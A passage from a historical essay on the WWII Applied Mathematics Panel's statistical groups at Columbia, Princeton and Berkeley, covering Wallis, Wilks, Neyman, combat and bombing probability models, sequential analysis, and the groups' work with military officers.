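Wallis's account also has gaps. The best-known story about the group today is about Wald's work on damaged aircraft, but Casselman found only two vague references to aircraft vulnerability in the main article, and neither names Wald. Wallis described Wald's contribution in the rejoinder, after reviewing the group's history reminded him of it. Since he nearly left out work that later became famous, he probably left out other work as well.

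The surviving papers fill only part of the gap. When the group's office closed in 1946, Wallis collected a large box of loose documents and kept it at home. He later gave it to Phil DePoy of the Center for Naval Analyses, which does research for the Navy. DePoy read everything in it, judged most of it not worth preserving, and kept only Wald's memoranda, which the center published as Wald (1980), *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability*. The National Archives hold the group's final report and other documents, so historians can still check Wallis's account against records from the time.

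### Samuel Wilks's double role

Samuel Wilks, a mathematical statistician at Princeton, edited the *Annals of Mathematical Statistics*, the main American journal in the field. He led the Princeton group and was the only statistician on the advisory committee, so his opinion must have carried particular weight when the committee decided whether a statistical question could be answered and how much work it would take.

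His interest in which group got the work mattered most to the other statistical groups. Neither Hotelling nor Wallis was on the committee, so the Columbia group depended on a statistician from another university to help judge the work it might receive.

This was probably less serious than it would be in an ordinary market for contracts. The OSRD paid only costs, so Princeton gained little money from an extra study, and skilled people were scarce, so the groups had little need to compete for work. Weaver also made the final decisions himself. But interesting problems and a good reputation were still worth having. To tell whether Wilks's seat made any difference, we would need to know how the committee divided the statistical requests among the groups.

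The Columbia group had an advantage because Weaver had set it up himself and his headquarters were also in Manhattan. Princeton's group had a New York branch, so Wilks had people near both the Panel's office and the Columbia statisticians. A technical aide could visit Columbia in an afternoon, but visiting Neyman at Berkeley meant days of travel across the continent.

Some of Wilks's work for the Navy eventually moved from the Panel to a direct contract with the Navy. This was a sign of success, since the Navy was willing to take over the cost. The Navy could now put its questions to the statisticians without the committee deciding whether to accept them, but the Panel lost some of its overview of mathematical war work.

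### Princeton and the B-29

Princeton also took part in one of the Panel's largest projects, a study of how to use the B-29 bomber, which the Panel carried out under contract AC-92. The B-29 had remarkable speed and range, but the manufacturers had rushed it through design and production. It had technical flaws, and the Army Air Forces had no established tactics for it.

Weaver's plan divided the problem among many places. Crews would make experimental flights near Alamogordo, under a contract with the University of New Mexico. At the Mount Wilson Observatory's site in Pasadena, researchers replaced the guns on model bombers with special lights and measured the pattern of light with photocells to show how a formation's fire would be distributed. Other teams would study the gunsights, the gunners' reaction times and the aircraft's vulnerability.

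Princeton University was to connect all this work. Under its contract, mathematicians would make "broad analytical studies" of bombing effectiveness and of what Weaver called the general economic theory of bombing. The plan named the university rather than Wilks, so other Princeton mathematicians may have done some of the work.

Weaver insisted that the Panel work on every part of the problem at once, because the results of one test would affect the design of the others. Army Air Forces leaders were interested in the flight tests and came around to the Pasadena experiments, but Weaver wrote in his report at the end of the war that they were "totally (and in most cases emphatically) uninterested" in the Princeton studies.

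Weaver was disappointed, and his account favors his own plan. He had a good argument that separate experiments would be hard to interpret without a theory to connect them. The officers also had a reasonable argument, though Weaver gives it little space. They had to send crews out in a new aircraft very soon, and they could learn something about it from a flight test even without a finished theory.

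Some of Wilks's clients therefore valued the work enough to pay for it themselves, while the client for the B-29 studies did not want Princeton's part. The Navy was getting answers to its own questions, whereas the Panel had added the integrating studies because Weaver thought the Army Air Forces needed them.

### Neyman's laboratory at Berkeley

Berkeley's group was older than the Panel and existed because of Griffith Evans, the head of the mathematics department. Evans had hoped to hire Ronald Fisher, the leading British statistician, but Fisher's visit to Berkeley went badly. Rojo (2011), in *Erich Leo Lehmann*, writes that Evans then heard about the success of Jerzy Neyman's American lectures and in 1937 offered Neyman a job without having met him.

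Neyman came to Berkeley from University College London in 1938. He had helped to create the modern theory of hypothesis testing, a way to choose between two claims while controlling the chance of error. He soon founded the Statistical Laboratory within Evans's department. According to MacTutor, the laboratory also served as a consulting service for the rest of the university, so Neyman's staff had consulting experience before they began working for the Panel.

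He had to train most of these people himself, as *A Brief History of the Statistics Department of the University of California* (Speed, Pitman and Rice, 2012) describes. He hired Elizabeth Scott, an astronomer who had been sitting in on his course, as a research assistant in 1939. Evelyn Fix, a high-school mathematics teacher who had come to Berkeley for a summer session, joined as a technical assistant in 1941.

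Neyman also carried a heavy teaching load. In one semester of 1939–40 he voluntarily increased it to 25 hours a week, and he was still the university's only professor of statistics when the war ended. Almost everything at Berkeley depended on Neyman and his students, whereas Columbia could find a specialist by telephoning someone's old classmate.

Erich Lehmann is an example of how the laboratory found people. He left Germany with his family in 1933 and reached Berkeley in January 1941 as a graduate student in mathematics. Evans advised him to switch to physics or statistics, which would be more useful in the war, and he chose statistics because he disliked physics.

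Lehmann soon regretted leaving mathematics. The methods of statistics seemed ad hoc to him and its assumptions arbitrary, and he arranged to return to mathematics under the logician Alfred Tarski. Before he could tell Neyman, Neyman offered him a job that might become permanent. Lehmann wanted to belong to a community, so he stayed. He worked as a teaching assistant in the laboratory from 1942 to 1944 and then spent a year on Guam as an operations analyst. The military's demand for analysts meant that a university group could lose people just as they became useful.

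During the war, the laboratory mainly researched bombing patterns. This took Neyman away from fundamental theory, but according to MacTutor he increasingly saw applications as a source of interesting problems.

Women had a different position at Berkeley than at Columbia. Neyman hired Fix and Scott as assistants in a laboratory that also taught students, so they could move from wartime work into academic careers. Both earned doctorates after the war, Fix in statistics and Scott in astronomy, and joined Berkeley's faculty in 1950. The Columbia group existed only for the war and had no students. However, Speed and colleagues wrote a history of the Berkeley department, so we hear mostly about the assistants who stayed there.

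### Why the Panel ended Neyman's contract

The Panel eventually terminated its contract with Neyman. Kjeldsen takes this from Larry Owens's 1989 essay on Weaver and the Panel, which includes it among Weaver's problems with the more eccentric mathematicians. Owens also describes how Weaver "bent over backwards" to make use of Norbert Wiener, had difficulties with John von Neumann, and discussed with Marshall Stone how to balance a suitable personality against good mathematics.

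This suggests that Weaver objected mainly to Neyman as a colleague, or to the way he ran his work, rather than to the quality of his mathematics. Weaver had practical reasons to care about personality, because the Panel's people had to accept questions chosen by others, answer them by the time the client needed, and get along with officers who did not know the mathematics. A brilliant statistician who could not do this might have been less useful than an ordinary one who could.

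In Neyman's defense, the contract left the method to the contractor, and the NDRC chose contractors for their ability, so a scientist could fairly object when the office paying him became impatient with how he worked. Weaver also risked mistaking independence for obstruction, especially in a group he rarely saw. And he was judging his own difficulties, since he both found Neyman hard to handle and decided what to do about it.

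Neyman's reputation among his colleagues gives some support to each side. In 1946 he went to Greece to help supervise the elections. He thought they were rigged, decided to check for himself, and refused to stop when his superiors told him to, so they relieved him of his duties for insubordination. An admirer would say he was doing what an honest statistician should, but the same habit could easily have caused trouble for the Panel, whose groups were supposed to answer a client's question and leave the decision to the client.

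He could be equally sure of himself with students. When Lehmann showed him a short paper, Neyman told him it was junk and not worth publishing. Lehmann sent it to Wilks anyway, and it appeared in 1947. Wald later credited it with introducing an important concept in his own theory of statistical decisions.

These episodes happened after the war or outside the Panel's work, so they can only make a clash with Weaver seem plausible, not show what the two men disagreed about. The accounts of Neyman's character also come largely from people close to him. Reid (1998), in *Neyman*, describes visiting him in his office when he was 85, and Lehmann (1993), in *Mentors and Early Collaborators*, writes about him as a former student. Speed and colleagues, who belong to the department that grew out of his laboratory, rely heavily on Reid and on Lehmann's memoirs. Owens's essay concerns Weaver and his administration,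 so it covers the dispute from Weaver's side.

We can probably reject the explanation that Neyman was too pure a mathematician for war work, which is what Compton had said of Morse's committee. Neyman kept his laboratory working on practical problems for the rest of his life. He valued consulting so much that Lehmann first had to persuade Neyman to excuse him from it when he returned to Berkeley in 1952.

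Evans's seat on the advisory committee did not save the contract either. He had brought Neyman to Berkeley and supported most of his plans, and he could have spoken for Neyman at the weekly meetings. He may have tried and failed, or he may have agreed with Weaver.

The termination did less damage at Berkeley than it would have done at Columbia, because Neyman's laboratory had its own university budget, students and consulting work, while the Columbia group depended on the war. The Columbia researchers scattered after 1945, although several stayed at the university and later helped to establish its department of statistics. Neyman directed his laboratory until he died in 1981.

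When the war ended, Jerzy Neyman organized a symposium at Berkeley to revive research in mathematical statistics. Hotelling gave the main address, on the place of statistics in the university, and Wolfowitz also contributed. In 1947 Neyman's Statistical Laboratory hired Charles Stein, one of Wald's students from Columbia.

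## How the groups produced answers under deadlines

The Columbia group's first question was whether a fighter attacking a bomber from behind should carry eight .50-caliber machine guns, which fire half-inch bullets, or four 20 mm guns, which fire fewer but heavier rounds. Wallis and his colleagues had a theory that could answer the question, but they lacked many of the facts it needed. The Panel's bombing researchers more often knew the right equations but could not solve them in the time available.

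### Cunningham's theory of combat

An ordinary weapons test examines a gun by itself and measures how accurate it is, how fast it fires and how much damage its rounds do. These measurements do not settle the choice between a gun that fires faster and one that does more damage. Cunningham proposed comparing weapons by their effect on the outcome of a fight, an idea he first sent to the British Air Ministry in November 1937.

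According to *The mathematical management of uncertainty in Britain and America*, his theory estimated each side's chances when both were firing. It used the weapons' specifications and assumptions about how much damage each aircraft could take and how the attacker would approach and withdraw.

An example with invented numbers shows why the bomber's return fire matters. Suppose a fighter with long-range guns has a 4 percent chance of shooting down the bomber in each second of the fight, and the bomber has a 2 percent chance of shooting down the fighter. A second fighter has more destructive guns but must come closer to use them. Its chance is 5 percent per second, but the bomber's rises to 4 percent.

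Against a target that does not shoot back, the second fighter is better. In a fight to the finish where each side's chance per second of downing the other stays constant, a side's probability of winning is roughly its own chance divided by the sum of the two. The first fighter therefore wins about 4/6 of its fights, or 67 percent, and the second wins about 5/9, or 56 percent.

Thomas stresses that the mathematicians did not regard such models as true pictures of combat. A designer could use the theory to work out which guns to prefer, given what he already believed about the fight, so the recommendation could be wrong if his beliefs were. Cunningham's section in Britain could correct some of its assumptions because it worked closely with scientists attached to military commands, who sent back fairly reliable combat data. The Columbia group had to ask people with air combat experience instead.

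### Ranges instead of guesses

The group first listed everything it needed to know to get an answer from the theory. Weaver's summary of the list includes the nature of the combat, the guns on both aircraft, the accuracy of each side's fire and how much it varied, the ammunition, and the vulnerability of the aircraft. The researchers then discussed these items at length with experienced officers. Nobody knew the true value of many of them, but the officers and researchers could agree on low and high estimates that almost certainly had the true value between them.

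The ranges made the following procedure possible.

1. Choose a value for each unknown from within its agreed range.
2. Use the theory to calculate which set of guns gives the fighter the better chance.
3. Repeat the calculation with other values from the ranges.
4. If the same guns win every time, the unknowns do not affect the choice and nobody needs to measure them. If the winner changes, find the unknown that changed it.

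This procedure replaced difficult measurements with a lot of arithmetic. Testing a low, a middle and a high value for each of five unknowns, in every combination, would take 243 calculations for each set of guns. Columbia's staff of about 30 human computers made this kind of work practical.

The group tried five assumptions about vulnerability. The eight .50-caliber guns came out ahead under four of them, but under the fifth, the four 20 mm guns had a 20 percent advantage in winning the duel.

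The .50-caliber guns did better under four of the five assumptions, but that did not settle the choice. The officers had agreed that the truth lay somewhere in the range, not that each assumption was equally likely. If the fifth described real bombers, the 20 mm guns were the better choice. Differences in vulnerability could easily reverse the result. If the .50-caliber guns scored three hits for every one by the 20 mm guns, for instance, the 20 mm guns would be better only if each of their hits was more than about three times as likely to bring the bomber down.

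Weaver called the study "necessarily inconclusive" but thought it useful because it showed exactly what information a conclusive answer would require and supplied the methods for using it. Someone planning firing tests now knew that the bomber's vulnerability could reverse the decision. One of the group's reports recommended using the theory generally to plan tests in this way.

Weaver had promoted Cunningham's papers and had asked for the group that interpreted them, so he had reason to judge the result favorably. An officer who had to order guns that month could fairly have objected that he still did not know which to buy, but he would have been worse off with a confident answer that depended on an unstated guess about vulnerability.

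The method was also only as good as the ranges, which came from people who might all have been wrong in the same way. More calculation could not correct such an error. Agreement among officers who had fought in similar aircraft and circumstances was weaker evidence than a measurement.

The same approach could give a much firmer answer when the decision did not change across the range. The National Defense Research Committee's final report includes a preliminary study of dropping bombs on a Japanese medium bomber from another aircraft. Nobody knew how accurately crews could do this, so the study tried a range of typical aiming errors. It compared a contact fuze, which needs a direct hit, with a proximity fuze, which sets off the bomb near the target. The results below are for an attack from above and behind, with a proximity fuze that works at 50 feet.

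| Typical aiming error (feet) | Chance of success, contact fuze | Chance of success, proximity fuze |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.072 | 0.735 |
| 100 | 0.021 | 0.280 |
| 200 | 0.0045 | 0.080 |
| 400 | 0.0011 | 0.020 |

The proximity fuze was at least ten times better in every row, so the comparison did not depend on the unknown accuracy. The chance of success ranged from nearly three in four to one in fifty, depending on that accuracy. The study could therefore recommend a fuze but not determine whether the tactic was worth trying. It also counted any burst within 50 feet as a success, although a burst at that distance might not destroy the aircraft.

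### All of one kind of ammunition

The fighter study also answered a question about bombers. Military specifications often called for a mixture of ammunition in a bomber's rear guns, such as five armor-piercing rounds to every two incendiary rounds, and Weaver asked why. The study found that against any fixed type of target, a gunner does best with only one kind of ammunition, and that the best kind depends on the target.

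Replacing a less effective round with a more effective one always raises the chance of destroying the target. Suppose 100 rounds reach a target, and each armor-piercing round has a 2 percent chance of destroying it while each incendiary round has a 0.5 percent chance. A hundred armor-piercing rounds destroy the target 87 percent of the time, but 50 of each type destroy it only 72 percent of the time.

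A mixture makes sense when the gunner does not know which target he will meet. Suppose half the targets are of this type and the two figures are reversed for the other half. Using only one kind of ammunition succeeds 87 percent of the time against one type and 39 percent against the other, an average of 63 percent. An even mixture succeeds 72 percent of the time against either type.

These numbers are only illustrations, but they show why Weaver thought choosing the right mixture had to start from how often gunners would meet each type of target. The study failed to settle its main question, but it produced this useful result, which no one had asked for.

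### One bomb on a rectangular target

Bombing raised a different kind of difficulty, as a simple case shows. A bombardier aims one bomb at the center of a rectangular target, and his errors along the target and across it are independent and follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If the target is a feet long and b feet wide, and the standard deviations of the errors are σx along it and σy across it, the chance of a hit is

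P = [2Φ(a/2σx) − 1] × [2Φ(b/2σy) − 1].

Φ(z) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity falls below a point z standard deviations above its average. A hit requires the bomb to be neither too short nor too long, which has the probability in the first bracket, and not too far to either side, which has the probability in the second.

Take a target 200 feet long and 100 feet wide, with standard deviations of 200 feet along it and 100 feet across it.

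1. Half the length is 100 feet, which is half a standard deviation. Φ(0.5) is 0.6915, so the first bracket is 0.383.
2. Half the width is 50 feet, which is also half a standard deviation, so the second bracket is 0.383 too.
3. Multiplying the two gives 0.147, or about one chance in seven.

An analyst who needed an answer at once could estimate the chance of a hit by dividing the target's area by 2πσxσy. This gives 0.159, which is about 9 percent too high. The shortcut works best when the target is small compared with the errors. By this estimate, halving both errors would make a hit four times as likely, but the full formula gives 0.466, a little more than three times the original chance.

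Targets are often not rectangles, and the calculation for other shapes can be laborious, so the Panel designed a graph paper that replaced it with counting. The paper divided the area around the aiming point into cells, most of them holding one thousandth of the total probability, with a dot in each. The user drew the target on the paper, scaled to the size of the aiming error, counted the dots inside the outline and divided by 1,000. The rectangular target above would enclose about 147 dots. The Panel supplied copies to operations analysts who asked for them.

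### Three bombs in a row

Now suppose an aircraft drops three bombs in a row, 200 feet apart, along the length of the same target. The bombardier aims the middle bomb at the target's center. To keep the problem simple, assume the spacing stays exact, so one aiming error moves all three bombs together.

The chance that at least one of the three bombs hits is about 0.33. Treating the bombs as independent attempts, each with a 0.147 chance of hitting, would wrongly put the chance that all three miss at 0.853 × 0.853 × 0.853, or 0.62, and the chance of at least one hit at 0.38.

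1. If the row lands less than 100 feet too far or too short, the middle bomb is within the length of the target.
2. If it lands between 100 and 300 feet too far, the rear bomb is within the length. If it lands between 100 and 300 feet too short, the front bomb is.
3. One of the three bombs is therefore within the length whenever the error along the target is less than 300 feet. This is 1.5 standard deviations, so the chance is 0.866.
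4. The row must also be within the target's width. All three bombs share the same sideways error, so the chance is 0.383, as it was for one bomb.
5. Multiplying 0.866 by 0.383 gives 0.332.

The front and rear bombs are aimed 200 feet away from the center, so each has only a 0.093 chance of hitting. A calculation that ignores this offset gives them too high a chance. Using the right chance for each bomb but treating the three as independent gives 0.30, which is too low. The shared sideways error lowers the chance of at least one hit, since it can make all three bombs miss together. But the spacing raises it by slightly more, because it matches the length of the target and so two bombs can never hit in the same attack.

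Other spacings give a lower chance of at least one hit, such as 0.30 at 150 feet and 0.29 at 250 feet. This agrees with the final report, which found that as the scatter of individual bombs shrinks to zero, the best spacing approaches the target's width in the direction of the attack.

### Deciding what counts as success

These calculations give the chance of at least one hit. Dropping the bombs with no spacing would give the largest average number of hits, 0.44 per attack, but all three would hit or miss together, so the chance of at least one hit would be only 0.147. The 200-foot spacing raises that chance to 0.33 and lowers the average to 0.33.

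The choice between these measures depends on the target. According to the final report, a unique target, such as the German battleship Tirpitz or a heavy water plant, would need a different approach from a campaign against a whole industry, such as synthetic oil.

In one case in the report, the spacing that gave the highest average number of hits left only a 0.015 chance of hitting anything in an attack. A different spacing raised this chance to 0.110 and reduced the average by only a few percent. A group that quickly maximized the wrong measure could therefore give its client very poor advice even if its arithmetic was correct.

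### When the formulas became too hard

Each bomb in a row drifts a little on its own, so the calculation needs one distribution for the aim of the whole row and another for the scatter of the bombs within it. Someone must calculate each bomb's chance of hitting for each possible position of the row, combine the chances for each position, and then average the results over all the positions.

The work in the combining step grows quickly with the number of bombs. If an aircraft drops 20 bombs, 15,504 different sets of five could be the ones that hit. The answer also changes with the shape of the target, the angle of the attack, the spacing of the bombs and the size of both kinds of error.

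The Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory had worked out the probabilities for very long targets, where only one dimension matters, and asked the Panel to extend them to ordinary rectangular targets. This became the most laborious computing task the Panel took on during the war. Workers did part of it on hand-operated calculators and most of it on IBM punched-card machines, but they still had to leave out many combinations of conditions.

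Formations were harder still, since many aircraft might release their bombs on a signal from the leader. Simulation made it possible to estimate the chance of success without solving the equations, however complicated the target or formation. In each trial, a person draws a random aiming error, draws a random scatter for each bomb, marks where the bombs land and counts the hits. The estimate comes from repeating this many times.

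Simulated attacks give only approximate answers. If the true chance is 0.33, a thousand simulated attacks will usually give an answer within about 0.03 of it, but a hundred may be wrong by 0.09. Halving the error takes four times as many attacks. According to the preface to the report's statistical volume, formal mathematics alone could not handle the common bombing operations, but it was powerful when combined with such synthetic methods and statistical models. The researchers combined them increasingly toward the end of the war.

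The bombing researchers also used an artificial raid to show that a shortcut could estimate crews' aiming error when photographs showed only some of the craters. Using data from an experiment at Eglin Field in Florida, they plotted a raid of 100 aircraft dropping four bombs each and picked 100 of the 400 craters at random. The shortcut measured how much more widely the craters were spread than the intended points of impact, then subtracted the scatter of the individual bombs. It gave an aiming error of 217 feet, compared with 224 feet from the most efficient method, which used all the data.

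### Assumptions the researchers knew were wrong

Almost all of this work assumed that aiming errors followed the normal distribution, but the final report states that they did not. Evidence from nearly every kind of bombing, in practice and in combat, showed more very large misses than a normal distribution would produce. Usually at least three quarters of the errors fitted a normal curve, and the rest were spread much more widely.

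The report calculates when this matters. If 90 percent of bombs follow a normal curve and 10 percent follow a curve five times as wide, an analyst who knew the spread of the main group but didn't know about the other would overestimate the density of bombs near the center of the target by about 11 percent, a tolerable error for planning an attack.

An analyst who fitted a single normal curve to all the results of real raids would do much worse. The few wild bombs would make the spread look so large that the estimated density near the center would be less than a third of the true figure. The report therefore warns against accepting the normal assumption uncritically when judging past raids, and notes that a few wild bombs hardly affect the median miss, which an analyst can find by counting. This example shows how the groups kept a convenient assumption where it caused little error and worked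 out where it would cause serious error.

### From tables to a slide rule

The large tables were of little immediate use to anyone planning an attack. Finding an answer between the printed values usually meant adjusting for six quantities at once, and the report says that trying this "would probably be a frustrating experience".

The Armament Laboratory at Wright Field wanted a calculator that would show the best spacing for a row of bombs. The researchers noticed that the chance of a hit changed very little near the best spacing, so they accepted any spacing that gave at least 99 percent of the highest possible chance. This let them fit a simple rule to the tables, and the Panel built that rule into a circular slide rule.

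The slide rule required an estimate of how widely individual bombs scattered, and the designers assumed that this scatter increased with the square root of the aircraft's altitude. The data supported the assumption only weakly, but the designers used it anyway because the best spacing depended little on the scatter.

The aiming error mattered much more for deciding how many aircraft to send than for choosing the bomb spacing. In one example from the report, aircraft carrying four bombs each attack a long, narrow target along its length. For a 90 percent chance of at least one hit, three attacks are enough if the standard deviation of the aiming error is 100 feet, but eight are needed if it is 200 feet. A planner who assumed 100 feet when the true figure was 200 would send far too few aircraft. Choosing the spacing from the same wrong figure would reduce each attack's chance of a hit by only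 about 3 percent of its value, though the loss could be much larger when the crew needed several hits.

The Panel learned from this where effort was worthwhile. A better estimate of aiming error could change the number of aircraft on a mission, but a more exact spacing would hardly change the result.

### How much time the Panel had

The Panel described its own pace in the preface, signed by Wilks. The bombing researchers usually had more time than operations analysts, but Wilks warned readers not to conclude that the work was leisurely. The time limits were very short for the difficulty of the problems, and deadlines frequently forced the groups to look for stop-gap solutions. New requests then usually kept them from going back to tidy up those solutions.

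Weaver had defended stop-gap work before anyone pressed him to. When Edwin Paxson complained at Eglin Field that the Panel was doing nothing about a particular gunsight, Weaver was surprised and replied that the sight had nothing to do with the Panel. Paxson said that operations analysts could handle urgent tactical problems on the spot and the NDRC could handle long-range development, but many problems fell between the two. According to Thomas, Weaver answered that the Panel's leaders had been "preaching exactly this same philosophy" for a year or more. Paxson joined the Panel in August 1944 as its expert on aerial gunnery. The exchange suggests that the Panel was more consistent in supporting stop-gap work than in looking for it, since an outsider had to point out the gap.

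Deadlines also affected what the researchers tried to produce. Weaver thought the Panel's main contribution to studies of the risk from antiaircraft fire was a way to finish the calculations "before the project became obsolete". He expected the specific numbers to go out of date quickly but the techniques to remain useful for as long as armies used weapons that destroy with flying fragments.

### Waste in the bombing work

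The bombing research began in 1942, before the Panel existed, as a fairly small study for the Armament Laboratory. It brought the researchers into contact with more than a dozen Army, Navy and NDRC groups, who sent more and more requests. By the end of the war it had grown to 19 studies, and three research groups were spending most of their effort on them: the Princeton group, Neyman's laboratory, and Jan Schilt's separate bombing group at Columbia, which mainly computed tables.

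Wilks admitted that some of this effort was wasted, at least in the short term. The groups occasionally put a great deal of work into problems that did not arise on a large scale in combat. He considered part of this unavoidable in war, but said "the real waste" came from continuing large projects after combat had clearly shown that other problems mattered more.

He gave two reasons. Work already under way tended to continue, and neither the Panel nor the agencies requesting the studies had close enough contact with the war theaters. The problem was worst early in the war and eased as the services learned to distinguish problems that mattered to current or likely operations from those that were merely unsolved.

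Wilks did not name the wasted projects, but the work on rows of bombs seems likely to have been one of them. By the time American daylight bombers reached Europe, the defenses were so strong that crews had to bomb in formation. Pattern bombing, in which a whole formation's bombs fall together, became far more important than the method described in the Panel's largest computing project. The Panel reduced its work on rows of bombs in 1944.

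Some of the work was still useful. The same formulas applied to spreads of torpedoes and to naval gunnery, the researchers adapted the results to attacks on ships and bridges, and the slide rules went to analysts who could use them. The early researchers also had sensible reasons for choosing the problem. British and German practice suggested that a bomber could risk only one run over a well-defended target, so dropping several bombs at once became more important. They were right about this but did not foresee how strongly combat would push crews toward flying in formation.

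J. D. Williams, who directed Princeton's bombing research, wrote most of the volume, and Wilks, who ran the Princeton group, edited it. They had no reason to exaggerate the waste, so their admission of it is credible. Their belief that waste was infrequent is less convincing, because they were judging their own work and gave no figures. Wilks's remarks on waste also concern only the bombing research, so we can learn little from them about how often the Panel's other studies were wasted.

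The report also had a deadline. According to a notice at the front, its authors and editors worked "under great pressure," errors inevitably got past the proofreaders, and readers should report any they find.

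## How academics and officers worked together

Samuel Wilks blamed some of the Panel's wasted bombing work on too little contact with the war theaters. The Panel had no standard way to create that contact, such as attaching an officer to each study or sending a mathematician to each command. Some officers discussed a problem with the researchers in person, and others supplied estimates for a study already under way. Technical aides carried questions between people who never met. A few mathematicians worked at military testing grounds, and others trained as operations analysts and left for commands overseas.

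The Navy's antisubmarine analysts followed a different plan. They worked inside the fleet's headquarters and spent much of the war at its bases.

### A Navy captain's objection

Sequential analysis, the Columbia group's method for ending a test early, grew out of a conversation between Wallis and Captain Garret Schuyler of the Navy about a test that would compare two kinds of ordnance by firing thousands of rounds. Schuyler objected that such a test could be wasteful, because an experienced ordnance officer watching it might see after a few thousand rounds, or even a few hundred, that the new method was plainly worse than the old one or far better than anyone had hoped. He asked whether there could be a mechanical rule for when to stop.

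Wallis described what happened next in his letter of 1950, from which Conversable Economist quotes at length.

1. Wallis worked on the question himself. He saw that it might pay to use a test that was less efficient than the standard one when run to the end, if it offered a good chance of stopping early.
2. After Friedman joined him at Columbia in 1943, the two men discussed the idea many times and made some progress.
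3. Walking home from the office along Morningside Drive, they considered giving the idea away. Friedman thought it might be bigger than anything either of them would hit on again. He was fairly confident that they could work it out, but Wallis doubted his own mathematics. They knew they might get no credit if they handed it over, and they accepted that.
4. They took the idea to Abraham Wald, who was unenthusiastic at their first meeting. He telephoned the next day to say that it made sense, but he expected tests of this kind to be less powerful than the existing ones, meaning less likely to detect a real difference.
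5. A day later Wald telephoned again. Such tests existed, they were more powerful, and he could explain how to construct them.

*Testing randomness* (2019) puts Wald's design of the test in April 1943, so the idea moved quickly once Friedman had arrived.

Conversable Economist calls the officer an army general, but this seems to be a mistake. Friedman later quoted Wallis's account with Schuyler's name and naval rank, and William Thomas's *The mathematical management of uncertainty in Britain and America* also says the question came from the Navy. According to Thomas, inspectors already felt justified in ending a test early when a batch was obviously good or bad, and the Navy asked the Columbia group whether this was legitimate and what rule inspectors should follow. The two accounts could both be true, since Schuyler may have been speaking for many inspectors. But Thomas's account suggests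 the method was more a response to a common practice in industry than one captain's idea.

Schuyler told the statisticians that skilled observers of a test did not need the whole sample, a fact they could not have learned from their textbooks. He mentioned it while discussing something else, and a written request about the original test would probably have left it out.

### Estimates and interpreters

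In the study of fighter guns, officers supplied low and high estimates to replace missing measurements. Weaver explained in his end-of-war report on air warfare why one officer's knowledge was not enough for such questions. He imagined a colonel choosing which radar bombsight to develop, who "cannot possibly himself know all the necessary things". The colonel would need to know how accurate the bombing would be, what targets the enemy offered, how long it took to train bombardiers, what supplies the theater could handle and how soon the war plans required the sight.

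A group that relied on a single officer would have shared the gaps in his knowledge. Long discussions with several officers reduced this risk but took a good deal of their time.

Clients who dealt with the Panel through Mina Rees or another technical aide had less to explain. But the researchers might hear only the aide's restatement of the question and miss the kind of passing remark that Schuyler made to Wallis. The aides must have recovered some of what a written request left out through their visits to the groups and their links with the services.

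### Advice during the Battle of the Bulge

Tunguz, in *clandestine statisticians*, repeats a story about the German offensive in Belgium and Luxembourg that began on December 16, 1944. Several high-ranking Army officers flew from the battle to Washington, spent a day discussing how to set proximity fuzes so that artillery shells would burst above ground troops, and flew back to put the advice into effect. Friedman, of the Columbia group, was one of the people who advised them.

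The story comes from Wallis, who published it more than thirty-five years later. Tunguz's retelling does not independently confirm the story and includes neither the officers' names nor any battlefield results.

The story is plausible because the Columbia group did study the best fuze settings for bursts over ground troops, one of the projects Wallis listed, and because the Army had very little experience with these shells on land. Allen, writing for the Warfare History Network, describes how Colonel George Axelson of the 406th Artillery Group received a call for help on the first morning of the offensive. Axelson had just been issued the new secret shells, and he ordered his gunners to fire them although Eisenhower had not yet given permission. Officers whose men had started using a weapon in the middle of a battle had good reason to look for someone who understood it.

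It is harder to explain why senior officers would leave a battle and cross the Atlantic twice in winter for one day of discussion when they could have sent the question by cable. They may have wanted to question the experts directly, or had other business in Washington that Wallis did not know about. It is reasonable to accept that the group gave urgent advice on the fuzes, but the details of the visit depend on Wallis's memory.

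If the meeting happened as he described, the advisers could answer in a day because Friedman had already been asked to study the fuzes and had done so. Nobody could have designed firing tests, carried them out and analyzed the results in that time.

### Edwin Paxson at Eglin Field

Edwin Paxson complained to Weaver about the neglected gunsight while consulting at Eglin Field, where the Army Air Forces tested weapons and equipment. He used the term "stop-gap problems" for work that neither the operations analysts nor the NDRC's long-range programs would take up, and he thought the Panel should work on them routinely.

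His post made the gap easy to see. The proving ground received equipment that crews would soon have to use in combat but that was too late in development for the laboratories to redesign. An analyst overseas would discover its faults only after it arrived, and the mathematicians in New York might never hear about them because nobody had sent a request.

Weaver went back to New York thinking that the Panel should do everything it could to help Paxson. By July 1944 he wanted Paxson on the Panel's own staff, and he needed permission from Gardner and Bowles before Paxson could move the next month. The Panel's new expert arrived as it was starting its study of the B-29, which involved a large gunnery problem.

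The move brought the Panel someone who knew what the proving ground needed, but took him away from Eglin. Paxson had been useful partly because he was outside Weaver's group and could tell Weaver what it had missed. Thomas bases his account of the exchange on Weaver's own notes, which record Weaver's surprise.

### Training analysts for the commands

Military commands wanted scientists who could work beside them, and the Panel began a program to train mathematicians as operations analysts. According to Kjeldsen, other parts of the NDRC had their own programs, and historians count the Panel's among its great successes. Mathematicians were in demand for this work. The mathematician Barkley Rosser recalled that generals and admirals thought operations research was wonderful and that nobody could have convinced them it was not mathematics.

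An analyst at a command had a much wider job than a researcher at Columbia or Princeton. In 1944, Lawrence University in Wisconsin lent the mathematician Andrew Berry to the Fifth and Thirteenth Air Forces in the Pacific. Among other things, he worked on a better gunsight for the side gunners on B-24 bombers.

British scientists, who had been doing this work since before the war, also trained American analysts. The Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963) records that the research section of the RAF's Bomber Command trained the analysts of the American Eighth Air Force in 1942. Those analysts learned from people who were already studying raids on Germany, while the Panel's trainees learned more from mathematicians who had been short of combat data.

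Training analysts may also have helped the Panel's own bombing studies, because the mathematicians it trained presumably knew which data its researchers needed and whom to ask for help with a difficult calculation.

### Why Bush resisted

Operations research came from Britain. In July 1938 an air defense exercise confirmed that radar could detect aircraft, but the system as a whole fell far short of what the defenders needed. A. P. Rowe, who ran the radar research station at Bawdsey, proposed that scientists study how people used the equipment as well as how it worked. By the summer of 1941 the Royal Air Force was forming research sections throughout its commands.

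Vannevar Bush knew about this from the beginning of 1941, because the NDRC's London office was in direct contact with the British groups. H. P. Robertson, a Princeton physicist, and the architect John Burchard brought home a British group's data on bomb damage. Robertson urged that similar work start in the United States, but Bush took no action.

Kjeldsen, following Eric Rau, traces this to the distance Bush had put between scientists and officers to protect the universities. Operations research was meant to close that distance. If the OSRD sponsored it, commanders would in practice set the problems for some of its scientists, so Bush held that the services should recruit and run any operations research groups themselves.

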